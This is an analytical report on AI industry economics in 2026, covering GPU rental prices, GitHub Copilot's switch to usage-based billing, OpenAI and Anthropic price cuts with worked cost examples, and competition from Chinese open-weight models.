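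Owners of scarce chips have lately been making more from the shortage than Nvidia has. Several firms track the rental price of the B200, one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, and they report different figures.

| Price per chip-hour, November to December 2026 | Latest | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| B200, Ornn | $8.92 | $6.38 three months before |
| B200, SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | $5.52 three months before |
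| Small Blackwell clusters, SpaceX's asking price | $10–12 | $15–15.50 before its November cut |
| H200, an older Nvidia chip, market rate | $6.53 | – |
| Newest generation, median posted price | $5.45 | $2.12 in October 2024 |

The two B200 indices come from *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Parekh gives the SpaceX and H200 prices. Sarı gives the median, which is lower partly because it includes a consumer graphics card.

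All of the B200 prices are far above the $2.30 to $3.50 an hour that an owner needs over the life of a chip. 中财网 reports that a cloud company can recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months. The gigawatt example gives a similar result, since $8.92 an hour adds up to $60,000 in 280 days, before running costs. Such returns are unlikely to last for six years.

Most computing isn't sold at these prices. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Tunguz quotes, puts the base cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, or roughly $2.90 to $4.30 per chip-hour. A model company with long contracts pays about this much, but one that runs short of capacity pays two or three times as much, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

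The shortage began with demand for agents. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rents for the older H100 chip rose 40 per cent earlier in 2026. It attributes the rise to the popularity of Claude Code and open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised money on chips.

Rents then kept rising while token prices fell. Phillips concludes that the industry's cost structure is "underwater" and getting worse. According to Parekh, B200 rents have risen 48 per cent since late August, while Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49 per cent. If Anthropic rented all its chips at market prices, and each chip produced as many tokens as before, its gross margin would fall from 85 per cent to about 56 per cent. That is a severe drop, but Anthropic would still earn more from requests than it spent serving them. Long contracts and more efficient models would make the drop smaller.

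### If there were too many chips

Signs of spare capacity appeared in late November. Parekh reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them to new tenants for about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market. Rents for the newer B300 had fallen 24 per cent since mid-October, according to Ornn's index. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also in The Information, cites brokers who say that some start-ups are quietly looking for tenants to take over their servers.

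The firms that compile the indices are less worried. Сизов reports that Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that a new US rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies had caused a single small dip. The head of one chip-rental company estimated that the rule would return perhaps a gigawatt of computing to the market, too little to cause a glut. Both accounts can be right, since the B200's rent is about 9 per cent below its early November peak but still far above its August level. A glut would more likely come in 2027, with the rise in chip shipments.

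Cheaper chips would quickly reduce serving costs for any model company that rents them by the month. If its rent fell from $6.62 an hour to $3.50, the cost of a token would fall by nearly half. A company tied to a ten-year contract would keep paying the agreed price while rivals with shorter contracts undercut it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed very large long-term contracts, so a glut of chips would help their customers more than the companies themselves.

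Data-centre owners without long-term tenants would lose money too, and soon after so would their lenders. JPMorgan expects debt to finance $4.1 trillion of the $5.5 trillion, and Estrada reports that loans cover, on average, more than 85 per cent of a project's cost. An owner who borrowed 85 per cent of the cost of the $38 billion data centre would have put in $5.7 billion. If rents settled more than 15 per cent below the level that repays the investment, the data centre would be worth less than the debt on it.

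To protect themselves, most banks still want a tenant with a good credit rating or a guarantee from one of the largest cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan*. It warns that lending will dry up once those companies can guarantee no more. Because of these guarantees, losses from a glut would reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which can pay for them out of other profits.

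None of this would force prices up for users. Like a bankrupt developer's model, a bankrupt owner's data centre would stay in use under a new owner, as long as rents covered the $0.9 billion a year spent on power and upkeep. New construction would slow until rents recovered, so computing capacity might become scarce again a few years later.

Nvidia would lose sales, and it has also taken on some of its customers' risk. According to 中财网, it has promised up to $118 billion in guarantees to support cloud companies that buy its chips. Nvidia earns that much in less than six months at its current rate of profit, but it would have to pay out when its customers had stopped ordering.

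## GitHub Copilot's move from flat fees to usage-based billing

On 1 June 2026, GitHub changed what subscribers to Copilot, its AI assistant for programmers, get for their monthly fee, which stayed at $10 for individuals. Before then, the fee covered a number of requests, and a long job for an AI agent could count the same as a short question. Now it covers a fixed value of tokens. A programmer who asks occasional questions pays no more than before, but one who runs agents all day may pay several times as much.

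GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, mostly resells models made by other companies, so its costs are unlike those of OpenAI or Anthropic. When a Copilot user picks Claude, GitHub pays Anthropic, so it can lose money on a request that is very profitable for Anthropic.

### Why the flat fee failed

Copilot may have lost money long before agents became common. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Lost $20 for Every $10 Copilot AI Subscription* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that in early 2023 the average user cost Microsoft over $20 a month more than the fee, and that some users cost as much as $80 a month. If so, the $10 fee would have had to more than triple to cover the average user's cost. But TechRadar's *Microsoft is reportedly losing huge amounts of money on GitHub Copilot* points out that the figures came from one unnamed person. Nat Friedman, who ran GitHub until late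 2021, said Copilot was profitable. The average may also include students, who used it for free.

At that time Copilot mainly suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. These suggestions are probably cheap to provide, since paying subscribers still get them without limit, but agents cost far more.

When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent might read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. Each step is a separate call to the model, and each call has to include the whole session so far. If a session takes 40 calls and grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, the average call sends about 100,000 tokens, and the model reads 4 million in all.

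GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists what Copilot users paid for each model in November 2026. With Claude Opus 5.5, the session would cost $2.96:

- 3.8 million tokens of cached text, at $0.20 per million, cost $0.76.
- 200,000 tokens of new text, at $5 per million to read and store, cost $1.00.
- 60,000 tokens of output, at $20 per million, cost $1.20.

Without caching, the same session would cost about $17. A single question with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output costs 8 cents on the same model.

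Each plan used to include a monthly allowance of "premium requests", which the more capable models used up faster. In April 2026 GitHub said it had become common for a handful of requests to cost more than the monthly fee. It stopped accepting new individual subscribers, tightened its usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 plan. A week later it announced usage-based billing.

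### What the fee buys now

Since 1 June, GitHub has charged for tokens at each model's published API rate and deducted the cost from a monthly allowance. The first allowances equalled the subscription fees, but *Usage-based billing for individuals* shows that individual subscribers had larger allowances by September.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Usage included, as announced in April | Usage included in September |
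|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $70 |
| Max | $100 | Not yet on sale | $200 |
| Business, per user | $19 | $19, raised to $30 for June to August | $19 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $39, raised to $70 for June to August | $39 |

The extra usage for individuals is a "flex allotment", which GitHub can change as model prices and efficiency change. If GitHub withdrew the allotment from Pro+, subscribers would still pay $39, but each token within the allowance would cost them 79 per cent more.

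Businesses have already had an increase of this kind. Their temporary credits ended on 31 August, and DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) calculates that included usage fell by 37 per cent on the Business plan and 44 per cent on Enterprise. A firm using exactly $70 worth of tokens per Enterprise seat went from paying $39 to $70 per seat for the same work.

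The choice of model can affect a user's bill more than the choice of plan. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna.

Subscribers who had used up their premium requests could previously carry on with a cheaper model at no extra charge. Now they have to upgrade, pay list price for more tokens or wait for the next month. Unused credits expire. Companies pool their credits, so 50 Enterprise seats share $1,950 a month, according to Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer*. Once the pool is empty, an administrator decides whether to pay for more. Individuals who had already paid for a year kept the old system until their plan ran out, but GitHub made models use up more of their requests.

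### A light user and a heavy user

Two programmers each pay $39 a month for Pro+. One asks ten questions on each of 20 working days, while the other runs four agent sessions like the one above each day. The table uses the November prices and assumes the old plan would have covered all this work.

| Monthly use | Value at list price | Old bill | New bill | Effective price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
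| 200 questions, Opus 5.5 | $16 | $39 | $39 | None |
| 80 agent sessions, Opus 5.5 | $237 | $39 | $206 | 428% |
| The same sessions, after upgrading to Max | $237 | $39 | $137 | 251% |
| The same sessions, GPT-6.1 Sol | $118 | $39 | $87 | 124% |
| The same sessions, GPT-6 Luna | $7 | $39 | $39 | None |

The heavy user can avoid the whole increase by switching to Luna, if a small model is good enough for the work. Someone who runs only one session each working day pays nothing extra even with Opus, because $70 covers 23 sessions.

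These increases apply only if the old plan allowed this much work for $39, and the weekly limits that GitHub tightened in April may already have prevented some of it. On the other hand, cuts in token prices have made the new system less expensive. With the older Claude Opus 4.8, the 80 sessions would cost $372 at list price, and the Pro+ bill would be $341.

The example is consistent with what users have reported. Chen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026*, describes heavy users of agents paying $150 to $250 a month on top of their subscriptions. These amounts are self-reported, and people with large bills are more likely to mention them.

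### Changes after June

In an August notice, GitHub (2026) confirmed that the fees for Business and Enterprise would stay the same. But from 28 September it changed the default setting for automated code review, in which Copilot checks a proposed change to a program, from "Lite" to "Balanced". GitHub estimates that an average review costs $0.25 on Lite and $1.50 on Balanced. For a company with 50 Business seats and 1,000 reviews a month, the bill for reviews would rise from $250 to $1,500, well above its pooled allowance of $950. The company can switch back to Lite. If it stays on Balanced, it presumably gets more thorough reviews, so the change isn't purely a price rise.

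The $10 Pro plan also now excludes more of the best models. In November GitHub (2026) made Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon available on every other paid individual and company plan. Carbon's introductory prices were due to double on 1 December, to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A Pro+ subscriber who used only Carbon would then get half as much work for the same $39.

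### What a flat fee would have to cover

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, its own programming agent, give an idea of the flat fee this kind of work would require. Across companies that pay by the token, Anthropic put the average cost at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, and 90% of users stayed below $30 a day. A reseller that paid list price for tokens would have to charge four to six times the Pro+ fee just to cover that average cost.

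Anthropic could charge much less. If its gross margin of 85 per cent applied to Claude Code, serving the average developer would cost it $23 to $38 a month. A flat fee of about $40 would cover that but leave almost nothing for research. This may be why Anthropic can still offer flat plans for heavy use when GitHub can't.

A flat fee set at the average cost also tends to drive away customers who use less than the average. Suppose nine developers each use $100 worth of tokens a month and one uses $1,100 worth, for an average of $200. If the seller charges everyone $200, the nine can save money by switching to a rival that charges per token, leaving the seller with one customer who costs $1,100.

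Real usage is nearly as uneven. The top 5 per cent of Claude Code's business users spend roughly $1,500 a month each, according to Amplifying's summary of Anthropic's prospectus. If the average of $150 to $250 a month applied to the same group of developers, this 5 per cent would account for 30 to 50 per cent of the group's spending.

One way for sellers to keep a predictable fee without losing too much on these users is to set a weekly limit. This caps what each subscriber can cost the seller, but the seller can tighten the limit without changing the advertised price. If the seller halves the limit, a subscriber who always reaches it pays twice as much per token.

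Higher tiers separate heavy users from light ones. CloudZero, which sells software for controlling cloud costs, describes Anthropic's $200 plan as a bulk discount. It estimates that a serious agent session costs $5 to $15 at metered prices, so one each working day would come to $100 to $300 a month. In April it was unclear whether Claude Code would require a $100-a-month plan. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* that Anthropic decided against this, at least "for the moment".

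Flat plans on this scale also need a ban on resale. SemiAnalysis calculated that a $200 plan can supply at least $8,000 worth of tokens. If subscribers could sell their unused tokens, even at a tenth of the list price, they would have reason to use up their full allowance, and light users would no longer balance out heavy ones.

Companies often pay for each seat, plus usage. Based on Larridin's totals for 100 developers, Cursor, a rival coding tool, charges teams $32 to $40 a month for a standard seat and $96 to $120 for a premium one. Extra usage can add to this. Anthropic's Team plan limits Claude Code to premium seats, so a firm can buy those for its programmers and $25 seats for everyone else.

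### How buyers responded

Many Copilot users were angry. The announcement drew more than 400 comments and nearly 900 downvotes on GitHub's discussion page, according to Enterprise DNA's *GitHub Copilot Ends Flat Pricing June 1*. One developer quoted by CloudZero complained, "You will get less, but pay the same price." GitHub had warned that people who used agents intensively would probably pay more. But Copilot has millions of users, and the downvotes are weak evidence of how many left.

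The evidence that buyers tried to get the same work done for less is better. Chen reports that engineering managers sent tasks to cheaper models and used more caching, much as Uber did after it used up its AI budget. In the example above, switching from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol halves the cost of a session, so a company that switched could run the same number of sessions on the same budget even if token prices doubled.

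Companies also gained firmer control over spending when GitHub (2026) introduced budgets for individual employees on the day the new billing began. According to GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, administrators can use such limits to block further use.

A fixed budget makes it very hard for a seller to earn more by raising prices. If a company allows each programmer $50 a month and token prices double, the programmer buys half as many tokens and the seller's revenue stays the same. Demand then has a price elasticity of one, and at that elasticity OpenAI could not have covered its third-quarter costs at any price. But companies can raise their budgets, and the users paying an extra $150 to $250 a month can evidently afford it.

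Cancellations would be a more direct measure of what people are willing to pay. GitHub offered refunds to individuals who cancelled before 20 May, but it doesn't appear to have published how many people cancelled. Even a count would be hard to interpret. GitHub had stopped accepting new individual subscribers, so their number could hardly have grown whatever people thought of the price. The extra credits offset much of the change for companies until September, and token prices were falling during that time. Customers who left Copilot may also have bought the same models through rival tools.

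Spending on Claude Code shows more clearly that companies will accept larger bills. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put average spending at $6 per developer per day and about $50 to $60 a month. A year or so later, the daily figure had doubled and the monthly figure had roughly tripled or quadrupled, which implies that developers were also using the tool on more days. Their employers were paying by the token throughout and could have stopped. The mix of customers may have changed, but the increase is too large to dismiss for that reason.

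These employers were paying more for more work, though. Anthropic's list prices fell over the same period, from $3 per million input tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 to $2 for Sonnet 5, so the growth in spending doesn't show whether companies would have paid more for the same number of tokens.

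## The price cuts of 2026

Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the rate for GPT-5.4. A month earlier, Axios had advised its readers not to get used to cheap AI. But by the end of September OpenAI was selling a better model, GPT-6.1 Sol, for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and its smallest model cost a tenth of what its predecessor had cost in June.

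### From June to November

Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), which collects the companies' announcements.

| 2026 | What changed | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 in three sizes | Sol $5 / $30, Terra $2.50 / $15, Luna $1 / $6 |
| 30 June | Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5 at an introductory price | $2 / $10, due to rise to $3 / $15 in September |
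| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% | Luna $0.20 / $1.20, Terra $2 / $12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancels the rise for Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol for at least three months | $4 / $20 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and cuts the price of cached text by 75% | $10 / $50, as for Fable 5 |
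| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Sol $2 / $10, Luna $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol and halves the price of cached text | $2 / $10 |
| 26 October | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra | $1 / $5 |
| November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

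Sonnet 5 comes closest to a direct test of the forecast that prices must rise. Anthropic had told customers that the introductory price would last until 31 August and then rise by 50 per cent. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of Terra, its mid-sized model, to $2 and $12. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic dropped the planned increase eleven days later, and that the company's pricing page now says it "will not occur".

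The best models became more expensive, at least at OpenAI, whose leading model cost $2.50 per million input tokens in early April, $5 in June and $10 in September. The price per input token has therefore quadrupled for customers who always buy the top model, though it has fallen sharply for those content with the quality available a few months earlier.

The companies' price lists for autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* and the equivalent page from OpenAI, together with the later releases, give these rates per million tokens:

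| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $0.05 | $5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, a length that a coding agent easily reaches.

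### What a task costs

Few customers pay an average price close to the list price. SemiAnalysis estimates that on agent tasks they pay about $0.99 per million tokens for a model listed at $5 for input and $25 for output. Most of the difference comes from caching, because nearly all the tokens in an agent's session are text that the model has already processed.

The agent session from the Copilot example costs $4.65 at Claude Opus 5's prices, which are $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. The session uses 4.06 million tokens, for an average of $1.15 per million, which is close to SemiAnalysis's figure.

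Caching can also reverse the impression that list prices give of two rival models. Here is the same session on the two flagships, assuming that it stays below the length at which OpenAI charges more:

| Part of the session | Tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached text | 3,800,000 | $0.76 | $3.80 |
| New text, read and stored | 200,000 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Output | 60,000 | $2.40 | $3.00 |
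| Total | 4,060,000 | $5.16 | $9.30 |

Astra's list price is 25 per cent higher than Fable's, but the session costs 80 per cent more. This assumes that both models need the same number of tokens, and they probably don't. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Astra would have to use about 45 per cent fewer tokens to match Fable's cost. If Fable failed the first time and had to repeat the whole session, the two attempts would cost $10.32, and Astra would be cheaper.

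Differences of this size do occur. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens to complete the tests in an index of model intelligence, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million. Opus cost 2.5 times as much per output token, but running the tests on it cost only 74 per cent more ($1,498 against $859).

张 reports that GPT-6.1 Terra's tokens cost half as much as its predecessor's, and that the cost of a task in one test of professional work fell to about a third. So the model must have used roughly a third fewer tokens per task, or cheaper kinds of tokens. It also scored 15 percentage points higher on the test.

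Because caching matters so much, a company can cut prices substantially without changing the rates that people quote. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it kept input at $10 and output at $50 and reduced only the price of cached text, from $1 to $0.25. Woolf argues that this cut the cost of using the model by 70 to 75 per cent, because cached text makes up 96 to 99 per cent of an agent's token spending. Woolf seems to have confused the share of tokens with the share of the bill. In the session above, cached text is 94 per cent of the tokens but was only 41 per cent of the bill on Fable 5, so the bill fell by 31 per cent, from $9.30 to $6.45. Forkast reports that Anthropic itself estimates savings of about 25 per cent on typical work and up to 45 per cent for agents.

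A seller can also charge more without changing its list prices. Anthropic's models since Opus 4.7 use a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and Anthropic warns that it may produce up to 35 per cent more tokens from the same text. Opus 4.7 kept the previous version's prices of $5 and $25, so a customer sending the same documents could pay a third more. The new tokenizer also reduces the saving from Sonnet's price cut. Sonnet 5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4, but if the same text produces 30 per cent more tokens, it costs only 13 per cent less to process. If Anthropic had gone ahead with the September increase, that text would have cost 30 per cent more than with Sonnet 4.

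Both companies charge half price to customers who can wait for their answers and double to those who want them faster. Anthropic adds 10 per cent for customers who want the computing done in the United States, and large buyers can negotiate. Price cuts also benefit subscribers, though their monthly fee stays the same. When OpenAI made Luna and Terra cheaper in July, using those models began to take up less of each subscriber's allowance.

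The average price paid also depends on which models customers choose, and a price cut can lead them to choose a more expensive one. Forkast mentions that Cognition, which makes a coding agent, moved its traffic from Opus 5 to Fable after cached text became cheaper. In the example session, that switch would have doubled the bill at Fable 5's prices but adds only 39 per cent at Fable 5.1's. Anthropic probably earned more from Cognition as a result, even though it charged less per token for Fable than before.

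### The price of a fixed level of ability

Comparing a model's price with its successor's understates how fast AI is getting cheaper, because the successor is usually better. Researchers therefore choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it.

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that the price per token of models that reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The fastest declines covered short periods, so they are a poor basis for a forecast.

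*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price of a token. This measure includes the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before answering, and it gives a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The paper attributes a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. That estimate uses only open-weight models, where competition leaves little margin to cut, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

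OpenAI has since published its own comparison, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), which puts the cost of a task on Luna at about 6 per cent of what models of similar ability cost a year earlier, a 17-fold decline. But OpenAI made this comparison on the day it cut Luna's price by 80 per cent. At the previous day's price, a task would have cost about 30 per cent as much as a year earlier, a decline of a little over threefold. That happens to be close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms alone.

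The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by only about half each year, presumably because it has to cover the models people buy, and many buyers don't choose the cheapest model that would meet their needs.

The estimate of 5 to 10 times a year is the most useful of these for judging the cuts of 2026, because it measures the cost of finished work. It implies a fall of 14 to 19 per cent in five weeks and 23 to 32 per cent in two months. OpenAI cut Terra's price by 20 per cent five weeks after announcing the model, which is about what the trend would predict. Opus 5.5 came out two months after Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* estimates that it costs 40 per cent less to run, which is somewhat ahead of the trend. (The lower prices alone save 36 per cent in the example session, and using about 6 per cent fewer tokens would account for the rest.) Luna's 80 per cent cut was far larger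 than the trend would predict.

### Cheaper serving, thinner margins or cheap rivals

The cuts have at least three possible explanations, each with different implications for margins. If serving became cheaper, costs fell along with prices, and gross margins should be about the same as before. If OpenAI and Anthropic were giving up profit to win customers from each other, margins should have fallen on the models that both most want to sell. If they were cutting prices on their weaker models to compete with cheap alternatives, margins should have fallen on those models but not on the flagships.

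Neither company publishes margins for individual models, so we can't settle this directly, but we can partly answer it from what they have published.

Both companies attribute their price cuts to cheaper serving. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite some of the software that runs its models. Chips can sit idle while data moves through memory, and the model looked for calculations that it could do in advance, skip or run in parallel (Willison, 2026). OpenAI says that this work helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent and that further experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company gave similar reasons for its September prices. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 takes less computing to serve than Opus 5.

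I see no reason to doubt these savings, but they are too small to explain Luna's price cut. If the two gains multiply, serving costs fell by about 30 per cent while the price fell by 80 per cent. Luna's gross margin must have been more than 71 per cent before the cut for OpenAI to avoid selling it at a loss afterwards. If the margin was 90 per cent, it would now be about 65 per cent, which is still healthy, but most of the cut would have come out of OpenAI's profit on each token.

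The pattern of the July cuts fits pricing against cheap rivals much better. OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model by 80 per cent and its middle one by 20, and left the largest alone. Companies often wait months after a launch before cutting a price, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited only three weeks, and mentions pressure from Chinese open-weight models. Woolf points to OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna at its original price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. In June, OpenAI's largest model cost five times as much per input token as its smallest. By September the ratio was 100 to one, and their running costs probably hadn't diverged that much in three months.

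This doesn't explain the rest of the cuts. GPT-6.1 Sol is a fifth of the price of Astra, and Woolf found the two comparable. Opus 5.5 is 40 per cent of the list price of Fable 5.1 and, according to Anthropic, performs about as well on most work. The two companies seem to have been watching each other. They released cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September, and a week later OpenAI adopted Anthropic's practice of charging 5 per cent of the input price for cached text. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 now have identical prices, as do Luna and Haiku 5.5 for short prompts. The companies use different models and chips, so their costs are unlikely to match to the cent.

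Ara Kharazian, the economist at Ramp, thinks this is a price war that reduces both companies' ability to profit. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him describing two fronts: cheaper models that businesses switch to, and direct price cuts on the most expensive ones.

### What the cuts cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026).

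By coincidence, that is almost exactly the third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. At the old prices, Anthropic would have broken even if customers had bought the same amount. This doesn't show that the cuts caused the loss, because some of the usage came from the lower prices, and the $5.0 billion of short-term computing that Rijo emphasises was a far larger item.

The price cuts had a modest effect on margins. Adding $600 million back would raise third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to $17.6 billion, so the cuts reduced revenue by about 3.4 per cent. If the gross margin would otherwise have been 85 per cent, the cuts lowered it by about half a percentage point. They had a larger effect on the adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19 to 15 per cent. If customers would have bought as much at the old prices, the cuts account for nearly three of those four points.

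So Anthropic has given up some margin, but not much so far. The third quarter doesn't show the full effect, though, because Opus 5.5 went on sale only nine days before the quarter ended, and Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 came later. At the third-quarter pace, usage charges bring in about $13.4 billion a quarter. If half of that work moved to models that cost customers 40 per cent less, Anthropic would lose about $2.7 billion of revenue a quarter, more than four times the reported effect, unless customers used more.

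Customers would probably use more tokens if prices fell. With the price elasticity of 1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated, a 40 per cent price cut raises the number of tokens sold by 76 per cent and revenue by 6 per cent. The effect on profit depends on the cost of serving those tokens. Starting from a gross margin of 85 per cent, gross profit falls by 7 per cent if the cost per token stays the same, and rises by 6 per cent if it also drops by 40 per cent. Even if competition sets the price, efficiency gains therefore determine whether a company can win customers by cutting prices without earning less.

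Anthropic, with a gross margin of 85 per cent, can also afford large price cuts. If it cut every price by 40 per cent and its serving costs did not fall, its gross margin would still be 75 per cent, but it would have less money for research. The same cut would leave OpenAI, whose gross margin was about 39 per cent in the first quarter, with revenue slightly below the cost of serving.

### Why bills can still grow

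Cheaper tokens make it worthwhile to use AI for work that previously cost more than it was worth. Suppose a company wants a model to sort 100,000 customer emails a day, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 200 for each. This would have cost $320 a day on GPT-5.6 Luna in June, and costs $30 a day on GPT-6 Luna now. A company that valued the job at $100 a day would have spent nothing in June and would spend $30 a day now, so its bill would have risen even though the price fell by about 90 per cent.

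OpenAI is counting on lower prices to bring wider use. Its *Building abundant intelligence* argues that wider use pays for the research and computing that make models better and cheaper again.

Some evidence supports the first step. Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many models, found that the average cost of a token had fallen to 43 per cent of its April level while total spending had risen, Woolf reports. Its customers must have been using at least 2.3 times as many tokens. Lower prices weren't the only reason, since the models had also improved, and Vercel may have gained customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the third quarter despite the $600 million.

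Buyers may start to take price cuts as savings instead of using more AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were objecting to their AI bills in June, before most of the cuts, and quoted one complaint that some open models are "as good without the price tag". OpenAI's annualised revenue was about the same at the end of November as it had been two months earlier, just after its September cuts. If its customers were paying less for each task by then, they had added only enough tasks to keep revenue level.

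## Chinese open-weight models and the limit they put on prices

OpenAI made its deepest price cut of 2026 on its smallest model, the one that competed most directly with cheap Chinese models. Many of those models are open-weight, so any company with the chips can sell them. A buyer who can get one will pay an American company at most the price of the Chinese model plus whatever the American model's higher quality is worth to them. This limits what American companies can charge, regardless of how much they spent on research.

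### What a better model is worth

For work that either succeeds or fails, the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the cheap model costs *c* per task and succeeds with probability *p*, the better model succeeds with probability *q*, and each failure costs the buyer *L*. The most the buyer will pay for the better model is

*c* + (*q* − *p*) × *L*

At actual prices, the agent session from the Copilot example costs $2.96 with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 33 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro outside peak hours. Suppose, purely for illustration, that DeepSeek fixes the fault 80 per cent of the time and Opus 90 per cent.

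| Cost of a failure | DeepSeek, including failures | Opus, including failures | Most the buyer would pay for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.33 | $3.46 | $0.83 |
| $45 | $9.33 | $7.46 | $4.83 |
| $500 | $100.33 | $52.96 | $50.33 |

Opus costs nine times as much as DeepSeek, and is worth the extra money once a failure costs more than about $26, or 18 minutes of a programmer's time at $90 an hour. If a failure costs $500 and DeepSeek is the only alternative, Anthropic could charge 17 times its present price for Opus and still keep the customer.

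The table assumes that the buyer bears the full cost of every failure. If automated tests catch failures at once, the buyer can try DeepSeek first and use Opus only when DeepSeek fails. The average cost is then 93 cents, and the success rate is still 90 per cent if Opus can do everything DeepSeek can. Anthropic keeps its price but sells only one session in five. This approach doesn't work for mistakes that nobody notices until they have done damage, such as a security flaw in a payment system.

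The most a buyer will pay for the better model depends on the gap between the two models' success rates, so this limit can fall even as both models improve. If DeepSeek's next model cost the same as its current one and succeeded 90 per cent of the time, and the next Opus succeeded 95 per cent of the time, a buyer who loses $45 on a failure would pay at most $2.58 for Opus. Anthropic would have to cut its price or find harder work that DeepSeek's model couldn't do.

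### Prices in late 2026

DeepSeek's V4 Pro has become more expensive. For a time it cost $0.435 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens. By September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed $0.66 and $1.98, and twice as much at peak times. The cost of the example session therefore rose from 15 cents to 33, or 67 at peak. Much of the increase came from the end of a 75 per cent discount, and the peak input price is still below the undiscounted input price. Peak hours fall within the Chinese working day, so an American office pays the lower rate.

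Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, costs $15 per million output tokens, up from $4 for Kimi K2.6, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) compared its pricing to that of Anthropic's mid-range models, though Claude Sonnet 5 cost less, at $10 per million output tokens.

Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has kept its prices closer to the low end. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, reports that in June its subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August.

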